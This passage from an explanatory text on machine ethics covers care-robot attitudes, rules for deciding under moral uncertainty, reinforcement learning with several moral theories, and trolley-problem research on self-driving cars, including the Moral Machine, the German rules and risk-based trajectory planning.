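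Participants from Mexico and Chile generally rated the robots at least as highly as the Americans did, but were less likely to expect to use them. Many mentioned cost and unequal access. When they wrote about fairness, they usually meant who could afford a robot, while Americans more often meant biased data. Most of the statistical differences in the study were small.

Participants often cited the same consideration both for and against using a robot. Some thought a robot would protect a patient's dignity during a transfer, because no one would see her exposed, while others thought being moved by a machine would take it away. Many valued measuring blood pressure by hand as a chance for human contact. Participants in both groups were also wary of using robots with psychiatric patients and children, who might not understand what the machine was.

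Surveys and interviews like these are good for finding considerations that designers have missed and for learning which robots staff would resist, but they can't establish that the staff are right. Caregivers may prefer a robot because it saves them work, and Londoño and colleagues did not ask patients. The participants also judged videos instead of working with the robots. The researchers sorted the answers partly into categories taken from care ethics, consequentialism and the *capability approach*, which focuses on what people are able to do and be, so it's unsurprising that these theories seemed to fit what people said. The disagreement about dignity is probably the most useful finding for a designer, because it is a reason to ask each patient which kind of lift she prefers.

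### The refused dose

The medication table treats "remind her again" as a single act with a single disutility. A virtue ethicist would say that it covers several different acts. The robot could repeat itself more loudly, or it could wait until the resident has finished her tea and ask whether something is wrong. A kind and patient carer would wait and ask. A designer working only from duties or utilities could add this option as a fourth row, but would first have to think of it, and practical wisdom includes thinking of such options.

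A care ethicist would ask why she refuses and what the pill round means to her. If the nurse used to bring the pills and stay for a chat, the resident may be refusing the robot more than the medicine. Neither a reminder nor a report would solve that, but changing the rota might. In the 2012 University of Twente article, van Wynsberghe observed that a robot couldn't talk a patient into taking her drugs. Robots with language models can now try, so the question is whether someone who knows her should have that conversation instead.

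A particularist would warn against assuming that any fact, even the number of refusals, always counts in the same way. Suppose Ann and Ben have both refused the same tablet three evenings in a row. Ann gives a different reason each time and seems confused, so the repetition is a reason to call the nurse. Ben has told his doctor that the tablet makes him dizzy and that he has decided to stop taking it, so each further refusal confirms his decision and is a reason to leave him alone.

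All three kinds of advice depend on someone with experience who knows the residents. They are also hard to audit, because an inspector can check whether a robot called the nurse after the third refusal, but not whether it acted wisely. A care home could have the robot report what it has noticed and leave the judgment to a nurse, but the robot would still need a rule for nights when the only nurse on duty is busy.

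## Choosing when ethical theories disagree

A designer may find the utilitarian, the deontologist and the care ethicist each partly convincing about the refused dose, but still have to give the robot a single program. She faces *moral uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which ethical theory is correct, and it can persist even when she knows all the facts. It differs from factual uncertainty, such as whether the resident's chance of serious harm is 0.05 or 0.08, which better medical records could reduce. It also differs from disagreement among the people affected. The resident may be certain that the robot should leave her alone, and her daughter equally certain that it should call the nurse, but the care home still has to choose a rule.

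In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) separate these problems and point out that moral uncertainty can enter a machine's decision at several stages. The designer may be unsure whether embarrassment matters at all, how much it matters compared with a risk to health, or how bad an act has to be before the robot is forbidden to do it.

### Three rules and one refused dose

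Suppose the designer has a *credence*, or degree of belief, of 0.6 in the utilitarian scores from the medication case and 0.4 in a theory that puts the resident's autonomy first. On the autonomy theory, accepting the refusal scores 0 because it infringes nothing, a second reminder scores −2, and telling a nurse scores −10.

The simplest rule, *My Favourite Theory*, is to follow the theory with the highest credence. Here that is utilitarianism, so the robot reminds the resident. A second rule, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend as the default, is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a theory. The rule treats moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty, so the expected choiceworthiness of an act *a* is

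EC(a) = Σ Cᵢ · Wᵢ(a)

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory *i* and Wᵢ(a) is the act's choiceworthiness according to that theory.

| Act | Utilitarian score | Autonomy score | Expected choiceworthiness | With autonomy scores × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −5 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Remind her again | −3 | −2 | −2.6 | −5.8 |
| Notify a nurse | −4.5 | −10 | −6.7 | −22.7 |

Reminding her comes first on the original scores. A third rule treats the theories as voters and weights each vote by the credence assigned to that theory. In a *Borda count*, for example, an option gets 2 points from a theory that ranks it first, 1 if it is second and 0 if it is last. Reminding gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 points, accepting 0.8 and notifying 0.6.

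My Favourite Theory is the weakest method, because its result depends on how finely the designer divides up the theories. If she learns that utilitarianism comes in two versions and gives each a credence of 0.3, the autonomy theory becomes the favourite. The robot then accepts the refusal, although under both versions of utilitarianism it should still give a reminder.

The rule also ignores how much is at stake. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a doctor called Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The whole vial would give the woman a welfare of 50 or the chimpanzee a welfare of 100, and half each would give both of them 49. Susan thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count fully or not at all. Splitting the drug is worth 98 if it counts and 49 if it doesn't, so its expected choiceworthiness is 73.5, compared with 50 for each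 of the other options. My Favourite Theory would never recommend splitting, because it is slightly wrong on both views, even though giving the whole vial to either patient risks a serious wrong.

### Comparing the scales of different theories

The calculation for the care robot treats one point on the utilitarian scale as equal to one point on the autonomy scale, but neither theory implies this. If the designer multiplies the autonomy scores by 5, accepting the refusal ranks first, as the last column of the table shows. Any factor above 1.5 has the same effect. Multiplying the scores gives the autonomy theory more weight in the total without changing its own rankings, as with Ben's utilities in Harsanyi's sum.

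A theory that the designer considers almost certainly false can still determine the choice. If the designer gives a credence of 0.01 to a theory on which accepting a refusal scores −1,000, that theory alone lowers the act's expected choiceworthiness by 10. Philosophers call this problem *swamping* or *fanaticism*. Bostrom (2009) raised another difficulty in *Moral uncertainty*. According to many moral theories, one should not always maximise expected utility, so a rule that does so across theories is not neutral between them. He suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence and the delegates bargain with one another.

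The designer can standardise the scales by subtracting each theory's average score from each of its scores and dividing the results by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they are spread. The credence-weighted totals are then about 1.01 for reminding, −0.22 for accepting and −0.79 for notifying. Multiplying the autonomy scores by 5 or 5,000 does not change these totals. *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness* (Leicht, 2023) proposes a related method that makes every theory's scores across the options add up to the same total.

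However, standardising can make the choice between two acts depend on whether a third is available. Suppose the designer's credence in the autonomy theory is 0.6 instead of 0.4. With all three acts available, reminding the resident has the highest standardised total, at 0.83 against 0.16 for accepting. If the nurse is off duty and can't be notified, accepting has the higher total. The robot would not have notified her anyway, since both theories rate that below reminding. But when notifying is an option, the autonomy theory's very low score for it widens the spread of that theory's scores, so standardising shrinks the gap between its scores for accepting and reminding. Removing the option changes the result of a Borda count in the same way.

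Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that rules that avoid comparing theories can also lead to a series of choices that is wrong under every theory. Suppose the designer favours utilitarianism on Monday and the autonomy theory on Tuesday. On Monday the robot can do something that is 1 point better than not acting under utilitarianism, but 10 points worse under the autonomy theory. On Tuesday it can do something with the opposite scores. If it follows each day's favourite theory, it does both, which is 9 points worse than doing neither under both theories. The same thing happens under a Borda count, or if the designer standardises the scores separately for each choice.

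Others look for a real basis for comparing theories. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that it should come from the content of the theories, including the deeper claims that explain their verdicts. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, would have the designer ask how much she would desire each option if a given theory were true. Her desires then provide a common scale, but two designers with the same credences and different desires might build different robots. MacAskill and colleagues recommend expected choiceworthiness only where theories are comparable, and other methods where they are not. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, offers a proof that, on very weak assumptions about what a moral theory is, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and every rule for moral uncertainty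 gives pathological results in some cases.

### Should moral uncertainty affect the choice at all?

The philosopher Brian Weatherson objects to the project. In his view, a good person cares about helping people and keeping promises, and someone who cares about "doing the right thing" as such makes a fetish of morality. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a conscientious person can care about both. They also distinguish two levels of "ought". At the first level, the true theory determines what Susan ought to do. At the second, she ought to choose sensibly without knowing which theory is true, much as a doctor who can't tell which of two diseases a patient has ought to avoid a drug that would kill a patient with one of them.

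A designer who is unsure which ethical theory is right may also be unsure which rule to use when theories disagree. She could assign credences to the rules, but she would then need another rule to combine those credences, and so on without end. This is the *regress objection*. The regress doesn't affect the decision under the original scores, because all three rules recommend a reminder. But if she multiplies the autonomy scores by 5, expected choiceworthiness recommends accepting the refusal, while My Favourite Theory and the Borda count still recommend reminding.

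Some philosophers look for conditions under which the higher levels eventually agree. Another reply is that people can reasonably act on a rule without first proving that it is right, as they do when they use expected utility for ordinary risks. Engineers have to accept something like this reply, because even a robot built to take uncertainty about ethical theories into account needs a final rule for handling that uncertainty, and someone has to commit to that rule.

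### Theories as voters in a learning machine

Kyle Bogosian argued in 2017 that earlier projects in machine ethics had not dealt satisfactorily with the disagreement among moral philosophers, and that designers should respond to it by building machines that are fundamentally uncertain about morality. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, about 26 per cent favoured deontology, 24 per cent consequentialism and 18 per cent virtue ethics. Bogosian described a framework for such machines and claimed that it removes common obstacles to putting moral philosophy into software.

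Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) credit Bogosian with the first discussion of moral uncertainty in AI but note that he provided no concrete algorithms or experiments. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, provides both. In their version of a Markov decision process, each theory has its own reward function, and the agent needs a single policy that each theory influences in proportion to its credence.

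They tested it in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A trolley moves one square at a time towards X people, where X is between 1 and 10. The agent can stand on a switch that diverts the trolley towards one bystander. Under utilitarianism, everyone harmed counts, so diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Under deontology, only harm the agent causes counts, so diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0.

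With these scores, an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness diverts the trolley from ten people unless its credence in deontology is above 90 per cent. If the designer multiplies the deontological scores by ten, the threshold falls to about 47 per cent. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same sensitivity to scale in training, so they used voting instead.

In *Nash voting*, a separate learning program represents each theory. It has a limited budget of votes, which it can spend for or against any action, and it learns to spend them so as to get as much of its own theory's value as possible. The agent takes the action with the largest total after weighting by credence. Ecoffet and Lehman found two flaws:

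- **Stakes insensitivity.** When there was only one decision to make, both programs spent everything on it. The theory with the higher credence won whether there were two people on the track or ten. If a second trolley problem followed, with an unknown number of people, the programs saved some votes when the first mattered little, and the flaw partly disappeared.
- **No compromise.** In another version, the agent could also push a large man in front of the trolley. Utilitarianism favoured pushing him and deontology favoured doing nothing. Diverting the trolley, now towards two people, was second best for both. Nash voting never settled on it, even when the credences were almost equal.

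Both flaws come from tactical voting. In *variance voting*, the agent instead calculates how much each theory favours each action and standardises the results using an average spread over all the situations it meets. A theory therefore still has more influence when more is at stake for it. Using this average would also avoid the robot's problem in the Monday and Tuesday example. Variance voting did respond to the number of people on the track, and it found the compromise.

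It had the same weakness that appeared when the nurse went off duty. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. The agent never took it, but its availability often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. They relate such trade-offs to a theorem the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. By this theorem, a voting rule that combines rankings of three or more options without using chance can't both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant alternatives, unless one voter's preferences always prevail.

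An agent could instead pick a theory at random at each step, with probabilities equal to its credences, and do what that theory recommends. But if a theory with a credence of 0.001 favours a catastrophic act, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of performing it within 1,000 steps.

Another failure arose because the agent makes decisions in sequence. In one grid world, it had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. Under a standard learning method, each theory's estimates were calculated as if that theory would also choose the next action. Utilitarianism therefore favoured the lie, but deontology then prevented the push, so the agent lied without any benefit. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by training the estimates on the actions that the whole system takes next.

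The experiments are useful for exposing flaws like these, which are easy to miss in a discussion of single choices. They are weak evidence about how often the flaws would matter, because they used only a few actions and hand-written scores, and each result comes from a single training run. Nash voting often failed to converge, and in those cases Ecoffet and Lehman chose the plot that looked most representative to them. They don't recommend one scheme for every purpose.

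### Hypothetical retrospection and the lost insulin

All these methods reduce each theory's view of a risky act to an expected value. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a different test, *hypothetical retrospection*. Before acting, the agent imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the decision would still seem right, given what it knew at the time. Suppose a company can develop either a beauty product or a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it may later regret passing up the chance to save lives, but if it tries the drug and fails, it has no reason to blame itself, because the risk was reasonable.

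Kolker and colleagues turned this into a planning method for what they call a *multi-moral Markov decision process*, which can contain several theories, ranked in order of priority or left equal. For every possible outcome of every plan, the planner creates an argument that it was right to choose that plan. An argument for plan A *attacks* an argument for plan B if two things are true according to some theory:

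1. the outcome under A is better than the outcome under B;
2. A was also the better plan in prospect.

Because of the second condition, bad luck alone doesn't count against a plan. A plan's *non-acceptability* is the total probability of its attacked outcomes, with each outcome counted once for every theory that condemns it. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest non-acceptability.

In the lost-insulin example, Hal can steal from Carla, which has an expected utility of −5, or wait two hours for his delivery, which has an expected utility of −8.4 and a 0.16 chance of survival. Suppose the planner considers only these two plans under two theories of equal rank, utilitarianism and an absolute ban on stealing.

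| Outcome | Probability | Attack from utilitarianism | Attack from the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, Hal lives | 0.16 | No | No |
| Wait, Hal dies | 0.84 | Yes | No |
| Steal, both live | 0.6 | No | Yes |
| Steal, one of them dies | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Steal, both die | 0.1 | No | Yes |

A utilitarian accepts stealing even if both die, because it had the better expected outcome. Under utilitarianism alone, stealing therefore has a non-acceptability of 0 and waiting has 0.84, so Hal should steal. Adding the ban on stealing raises its non-acceptability to 1, so Hal should wait. He should wait even if that gave him a 99 per cent chance of dying, because 0.99 is still less than 1. The method avoids putting theft and death on a common scale, but it does so by ignoring how bad each violation is.

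Kolker and colleagues added details to the example for their experiment. The delivery is 200 minutes away, and Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin, so his chance of surviving the wait is about one in 90 million. He may be caught on the way to Carla's house. After a theft, Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying in every ten minutes. One theory counted only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's.

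When the two theories ranked equally, the planner chose stealing the insulin, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. When Carla's theory ranked first, Hal had to wait at home. When Hal's theory ranked first, he stole the insulin, and the non-acceptability was 0. Adding a third theory that bans stealing absolutely, ranked equally with the other two, raised the non-acceptability to 0.237, but stealing was still the best plan. With a theory that permits theft if Hal compensates Carla, he left the larger of two sums of money, and the non-acceptability was 0.147.

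The objections behind the figure of 0.109 must have come from Carla's theory. Kolker and colleagues suggest that the figure probably comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but in their other results, giving priority to Hal's theory reduced it to 0 without making his survival any more likely. The figure also matches the chance that Hal survives uncaught and Carla dies. Hal's chance of living through two ten-minute steps and not being caught is 0.4² × 0.8 = 0.128. Carla's chance of dying in the remaining 18 steps is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 0.85, and the product of the two is 0.109.

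The ban added exactly 0.128, which is Hal's chance of getting as far as the theft. It made so little difference because he usually dies or is caught first. If he were more likely to succeed in stealing, the ban would count more heavily against the plan, which is strange because success might save his life.

The planner took between 52 and 77 milliseconds on a laptop, on a problem with only 286 combinations of state and time. Larger problems would be much slower, because each extra step multiplies the ways a plan can unfold, and the method compares the outcomes of different plans. Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially, and recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. Deciding whether to call a nurse about a refused dose could be one such problem. The planner would also let staff later inspect the arguments behind the robot's choice.

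### What the credences stand for

Ecoffet and Lehman say that the credences could come from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. If 0.6 is the designer's degree of belief rather than a survey result, the residents are subject to one employee's moral opinions, and she may well be overconfident. MacAskill and colleagues cite research in which people who said they were 98 per cent certain of something were wrong about 30 per cent of the time.

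If a probability such as 0.6 for an ethical theory comes from a survey, it measures disagreement among people. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) uses a statistical model to sort people into a few classes with distinct moral preferences, and treats the differences between classes as the machine's moral uncertainty. But the share of people who hold a view is not the probability that the view is true, because most people in a society may be confident of something false. A survey of philosophers has the same limitation.

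A fixed credence also works exactly like a value. An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness with fixed credences has a single reward function, the credence-weighted sum of the theories' reward functions, and behaves as if it were certain of a mixed theory. LessWrong's *Moral uncertainty* makes the related point that, for an AI, moral uncertainty functions as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it. Nothing that happens in the care home would change the robot's credence of 0.6. Ecoffet and Lehman's agents can switch to new credences without retraining, but a person has to supply them.

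An alternative is to look for a rule that people with different theories could all accept, rather than ask which theory is probably true. This is closer to political philosophy, particularly Rawls's later work. Residents, families and staff might agree that the robot should explain a dose once, accept a refusal, and report the refusal only if the medicine is on a list that the resident has discussed with her doctor. A utilitarian and a defender of autonomy could both support this rule without a common scale for comparing their theories. The agreement could also let Ann choose more reminders than Ben, whereas a robot that hedges between theories imposes the same compromise on both.

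Baum and Slavkovik warn that collective procedures can't replace moral judgment and only move it somewhere less visible. Somebody still has to decide whether the daughter gets a say, how to consult residents with dementia, and which voting rule to use. A majority might vote to have every refusal reported to the resident's family, and Ben could fairly object that his tablets are none of their business.

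Even so, political agreement seems the better model for a robot that several people have to live with, provided that each resident still decides some matters alone. A designer who is 60 percent confident in one moral view and 40 percent in another wrongs nobody by giving the second less weight, and a good argument should change her confidence. But when the residents are split 60 to 40, the minority have to live with the result, so they are entitled to a hearing and a chance to reopen the question. The designer's moral uncertainty is still a reason to be modest about the defaults she proposes, and she will need a rule for handling it in situations that the residents' agreement doesn't cover.

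## Autonomous vehicles, trolley cases and the ethics of risk

Residents of a care home can meet and agree on rules for its robot, but the people who share a road with a self-driving car are mostly strangers, and many never agreed to have the car there. Researchers have therefore surveyed large numbers of people online about what such a car should do when it can't avoid a crash. Most of these surveys are modeled on the *trolley problem*, which philosophers devised for a different purpose.

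### The original trolley problem

In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a runaway tram whose driver can only steer from one track onto another. Five men are working on the track ahead and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by having an innocent man executed. One person would again die instead of five, but most people think the judge must not do it. A theory that only counts deaths can't explain why the two cases differ.

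Foot proposed that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them, an explanation that did not rely on double effect. The driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few people as possible. The judge, however, would harm one person in order to help others.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the problem its name, tested this explanation with new cases. In one, a bystander can flip a switch to divert the trolley from five people to one. Flipping it would kill one person, while leaving it alone would only fail to save five, so Foot's view seems to forbid flipping it. Yet most people think the bystander may do so. They also think he may not push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Thomson spent decades trying to explain this pair of judgments, and late in her career she concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley after all. Both philosophers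 changed one feature of a case at a time to see which features matter morally, not to give practical advice about transport.

A self-driving car resembles Foot's trolley driver more than Thomson's bystander, because its makers sent it onto the road and it will hit whoever is in its path. On Foot's view, it should kill as few people as possible.

### Cars that people praise but would not buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) report six online surveys of Americans, with 1,928 participants in total. In one survey, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for an autonomous car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on the number of lives at stake, and only 23 per cent approved when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian.

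Participants were less keen to own such a car. Some imagined riding with a family member in a car that would sacrifice them both to save 10 or 20 pedestrians. Their median likelihood of buying it was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among several programs. The program that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for buying.

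Bonnefon and colleagues describe a social dilemma in which everyone benefits if other people's cars minimise deaths, but each buyer is safer in a car that doesn't. A law could require every car to minimise deaths, but their participants disliked that idea. Their median likelihood of buying a regulated car was 21, compared with 59 for an unregulated one.

Such a law could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, self-driving cars would prevent 900 of them, and the law would save another 5 people a year. Each week of delay would then result in about 17 avoidable deaths, more than the law would prevent in three years. The argument depends on people acting as they said they would in a 2015 survey about cars they had never seen, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that these attitudes may not last.

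Other experiments found broad support for saving the larger number. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had participants drive a virtual car and found that they generally spared as many people as they could. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, participants who took a pedestrian's perspective were more willing to sacrifice the passenger than those who took the passenger's. But even from the passenger's perspective, a majority would sacrifice the passenger to save two or more pedestrians.

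### The Moral Machine

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then helped create the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. Each visitor saw a series of 13 pictures of a self-driving car about to crash. In one, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. For each picture, the visitor clicked on the outcome they judged better.

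*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Its scenarios varied nine factors: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether the people were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. For each factor, the study calculated how much more often people spared characters with one feature than with its opposite, averaged over everything else. For age the difference was 0.49, so when a young group faced an old one, people spared the young about 75 per cent of the time and the old about 25 per cent.

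The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course were weak. Among the 492,921 visitors who also answered questions about themselves, gender, age, education, income, politics and religion did not reverse any of the nine preferences.

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

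- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and others, with a much weaker preference for the young.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence, with a weaker preference for humans over pets and strong preferences for women and fit people.

People in individualistic countries cared more about numbers. In countries with greater economic inequality, people were more inclined to spare characters of high status.

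The sample was self-selected, so it doesn't represent any country's population, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word. Researchers still use the data heavily. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) adapts the country scores to less deadly dilemmas for robots that run on language models. On the preference for sparing more people, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. The project's website rescales these figures so that the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1. Japan's score therefore doesn't mean that Japanese respondents were indifferent to the number of people spared, and a robot tuned on that assumption would misrepresent them.

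### Adding the option of equal treatment

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that a car should ignore gender. Bigman and Gray (2020) added such an option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, using samples chosen to resemble each country's population. About half had to choose which group a car should save, and their answers closely replicated those from the Moral Machine. The other half could also choose to have the car treat both groups equally.

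When respondents had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. When equal treatment was available, 97.9 per cent chose it. About 80 per cent also wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

In a reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They argued that the third could just as accurately have been worded "Indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection in another survey, whose third option had the car decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering personal features. In that survey, 92.6 per cent still favoured ignoring gender, but 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

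Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors, who had used sliders to state how much each factor should matter. Most visitors set the sliders for gender and fitness at or near the midpoint, which meant equal treatment, but the preferences for the young and for people crossing legally remained strong. Social status was the only factor on which visitors clearly contradicted their earlier choices. They had tended to save the executive over the homeless person, but then said that status shouldn't count.

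The sliders have a weakness too, because each started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have anchored the answer. Still, both methods suggest that people don't want cars to consider gender, fitness or status, so the two teams disagree about less than it first appears. Age is harder to settle, because the number of people who want a car to favour children seems to depend on how researchers ask.

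### Whether people judge robots by human norms

People may expect a machine to make a sacrifice they would not expect of a human. In 2015 the psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues tested this in two online experiments with 316 participants. In the scenario, a repairman or a repair robot could divert a runaway train so that it killed one person instead of four. Participants expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot and blamed it more than the human if it did nothing. They blamed the human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing.

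Whether people judge humans and robots differently depends on the case. In the previous story, the one death was a side effect. In a story used by Scheutz and Malle, the agent needed the one person's death as a means of saving the four, and participants thought the sacrifice worse than inaction for humans and robots alike. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, reports three studies of a national security dilemma. People applied the same norms to both kinds of agent but still assigned them different amounts of blame.

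Two experiments in *Humans, machines, and double standards?* found that people judged a human driver's action more favourably than the same action by a self-driving car. Giving the car human characteristics reduced the difference. A manufacturer could therefore program a car to act as a good driver would and still face more criticism than the driver, but the criticism alone wouldn't show that the car had acted worse.

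### From survey answers to a rule for cars

Anyone who wants to program cars from such surveys needs an argument with at least four premises:

1. Self-driving cars will sometimes have to choose whom to hit.
2. Those choices will be like the choices in the surveys.
3. The answers tell us what people want the cars to do.
4. Cars should do what most people want.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that self-driving cars will very rarely, if ever, face trolley cases, and that ethicists should study ordinary situations such as a turn across oncoming traffic. Operto (2018), in *Elementi di roboetica*, counts the popular version of the trolley problem among the myths about robots that distract from the ethics of the people who make and use them. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* claims that the dilemma never arises, because an emergency stop is always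 the best response.

Physics gives this some support. Braking and steering share a tyre's limited grip, so a car that uses 60 per cent of its grip to steer has at most 80 per cent left for braking (0.6² + 0.8² = 1). From 50 km/h on a dry road, it then needs about 15 metres to stop instead of 12. But "always" is too strong, since an emergency stop with a motorcycle close behind endangers the rider. Rarity is a good reason to spend less effort on these cases, but Bonnefon and colleagues point out that even improbable situations will occur when there are millions of cars.

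Nyholm and Smids argued in 2016 that programming a car for crashes differs from trolley cases in three ways. Thomson's bystander is alone and has seconds to decide, while engineers, lawyers and regulators can spend years deciding how a car should respond. Trolley cases also leave out moral and legal responsibility, which matters a great deal when one person in a crash was drunk and another was waiting at a bus stop. Finally, the bystander knows exactly who will die, while a car must act on probabilities. Suppose a car's sensors give a 0.6 probability that a shape ahead is a pedestrian, who would have a 0.5 chance of dying in a collision, while swerving has a 0.1 chance of killing the passenger. The expected number of deaths is 0.3 if the car continues and 0.1 if it swerves. The Moral Machine experiment included no questions like this, and Awad and colleagues concede that their assumption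 of certainty is technologically unrealistic.

The answers only partly reveal what people want, as the equality option and the change of perspective show. The same person may also answer differently in a virtual-reality headset and on a questionnaire. *How does the method change what we measure?*, which compares the two methods, says that such studies aren't meant to provide a blueprint for cars.

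Cars shouldn't simply do what most people want, as the Moral Machine visitors who saved executives over homeless people show. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* used Moral Machine answers to measure support for different ethical theories, but left out status, gender and fitness because none of its theories distinguishes between people on those grounds. Counting the answers as votes also requires deciding who gets a vote. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each of 137 countries as one voter, although their populations differ greatly.

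Few of the researchers who ran the surveys hold this last premise in such a simple form. Awad and colleagues say that public preferences need not be the main basis of policy, but that people won't buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant. The surveys support this much more modest claim, and a government can use them to see which rules it will have to explain.

Philosophers who defend trolley cases have a different reply, which Geoff Keeling set out in 2020. They use the cases to isolate a principle by removing details, much as a physicist ignores friction, and not to predict crashes. Even the calculation with the uncertain shape assumed that a passenger's death is exactly as bad as a pedestrian's, and imagining cases with certain outcomes is a sensible way to examine that assumption. This is a good defence of Foot's method, but it gives less support to large surveys, because her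 method requires people to explain and revise their judgments, while the Moral Machine recorded only clicks. We also can't learn how to divide risk fairly from cases that contain no risk.

### The German rules

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The survey results are consistent with some of these rules and conflict with others.

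| Question | German rules | Moral Machine | With an equality option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals? | Humans come first | Strongly favours humans | Not asked |
| More people or fewer? | Programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | Strongly favours more | Most favour more |
| Young or old? | No distinction allowed | Strongly favours the young | About 80% choose equality |
| Men or women? | No distinction allowed | Weakly favours women | About 98% choose equality |
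| Passengers or pedestrians? | People who create the risk may not sacrifice those uninvolved | Weakly favours pedestrians | Most choose equality |

The commission prohibited offsetting victims against one another, yet it allowed cars to be programmed to cause fewer injuries. It distinguished the two by when the decision is made. An engineer who programs a car doesn't know who will be in the crash, and the program can lower everyone's risk in advance. In a trolley case, the one person on the side track is already there, and diverting the trolley only harms him. The commission also thought that a genuine choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation to be standardised.

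The ban on sacrificing uninvolved people is what Nozick called a side constraint. Under it, a car may not swerve onto a pavement and kill one pedestrian to save two passengers, even though fewer people would die. The passengers chose to travel in a heavy machine that endangers others, while the pedestrian did nothing to create the risk. The rule is less clear when everyone involved is driving.

### Dividing risk in ordinary traffic

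In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to American crash investigators, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and they had made the software wait one second before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. Engineers had made the morally important choice long before the crash, when they decided how much danger to accept for a smoother ride. Unlike in a trolley case, nobody had to choose between victims.

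Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, offer a method for making such choices openly. At each time step, their planner generates many possible paths and estimates each road user's risk on each path:

R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would cause, from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where others will move. The harm depends mainly on how suddenly a person's speed would change. If road user A, with mass m_A and speed v_A, collides with B at an angle α, A's change of speed is

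Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle and is riding at 20 km/h. Her speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. A formula fitted to American crash data estimates harm from the change in speed, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and people without protection. The model does not use age or gender, as the German rules require.

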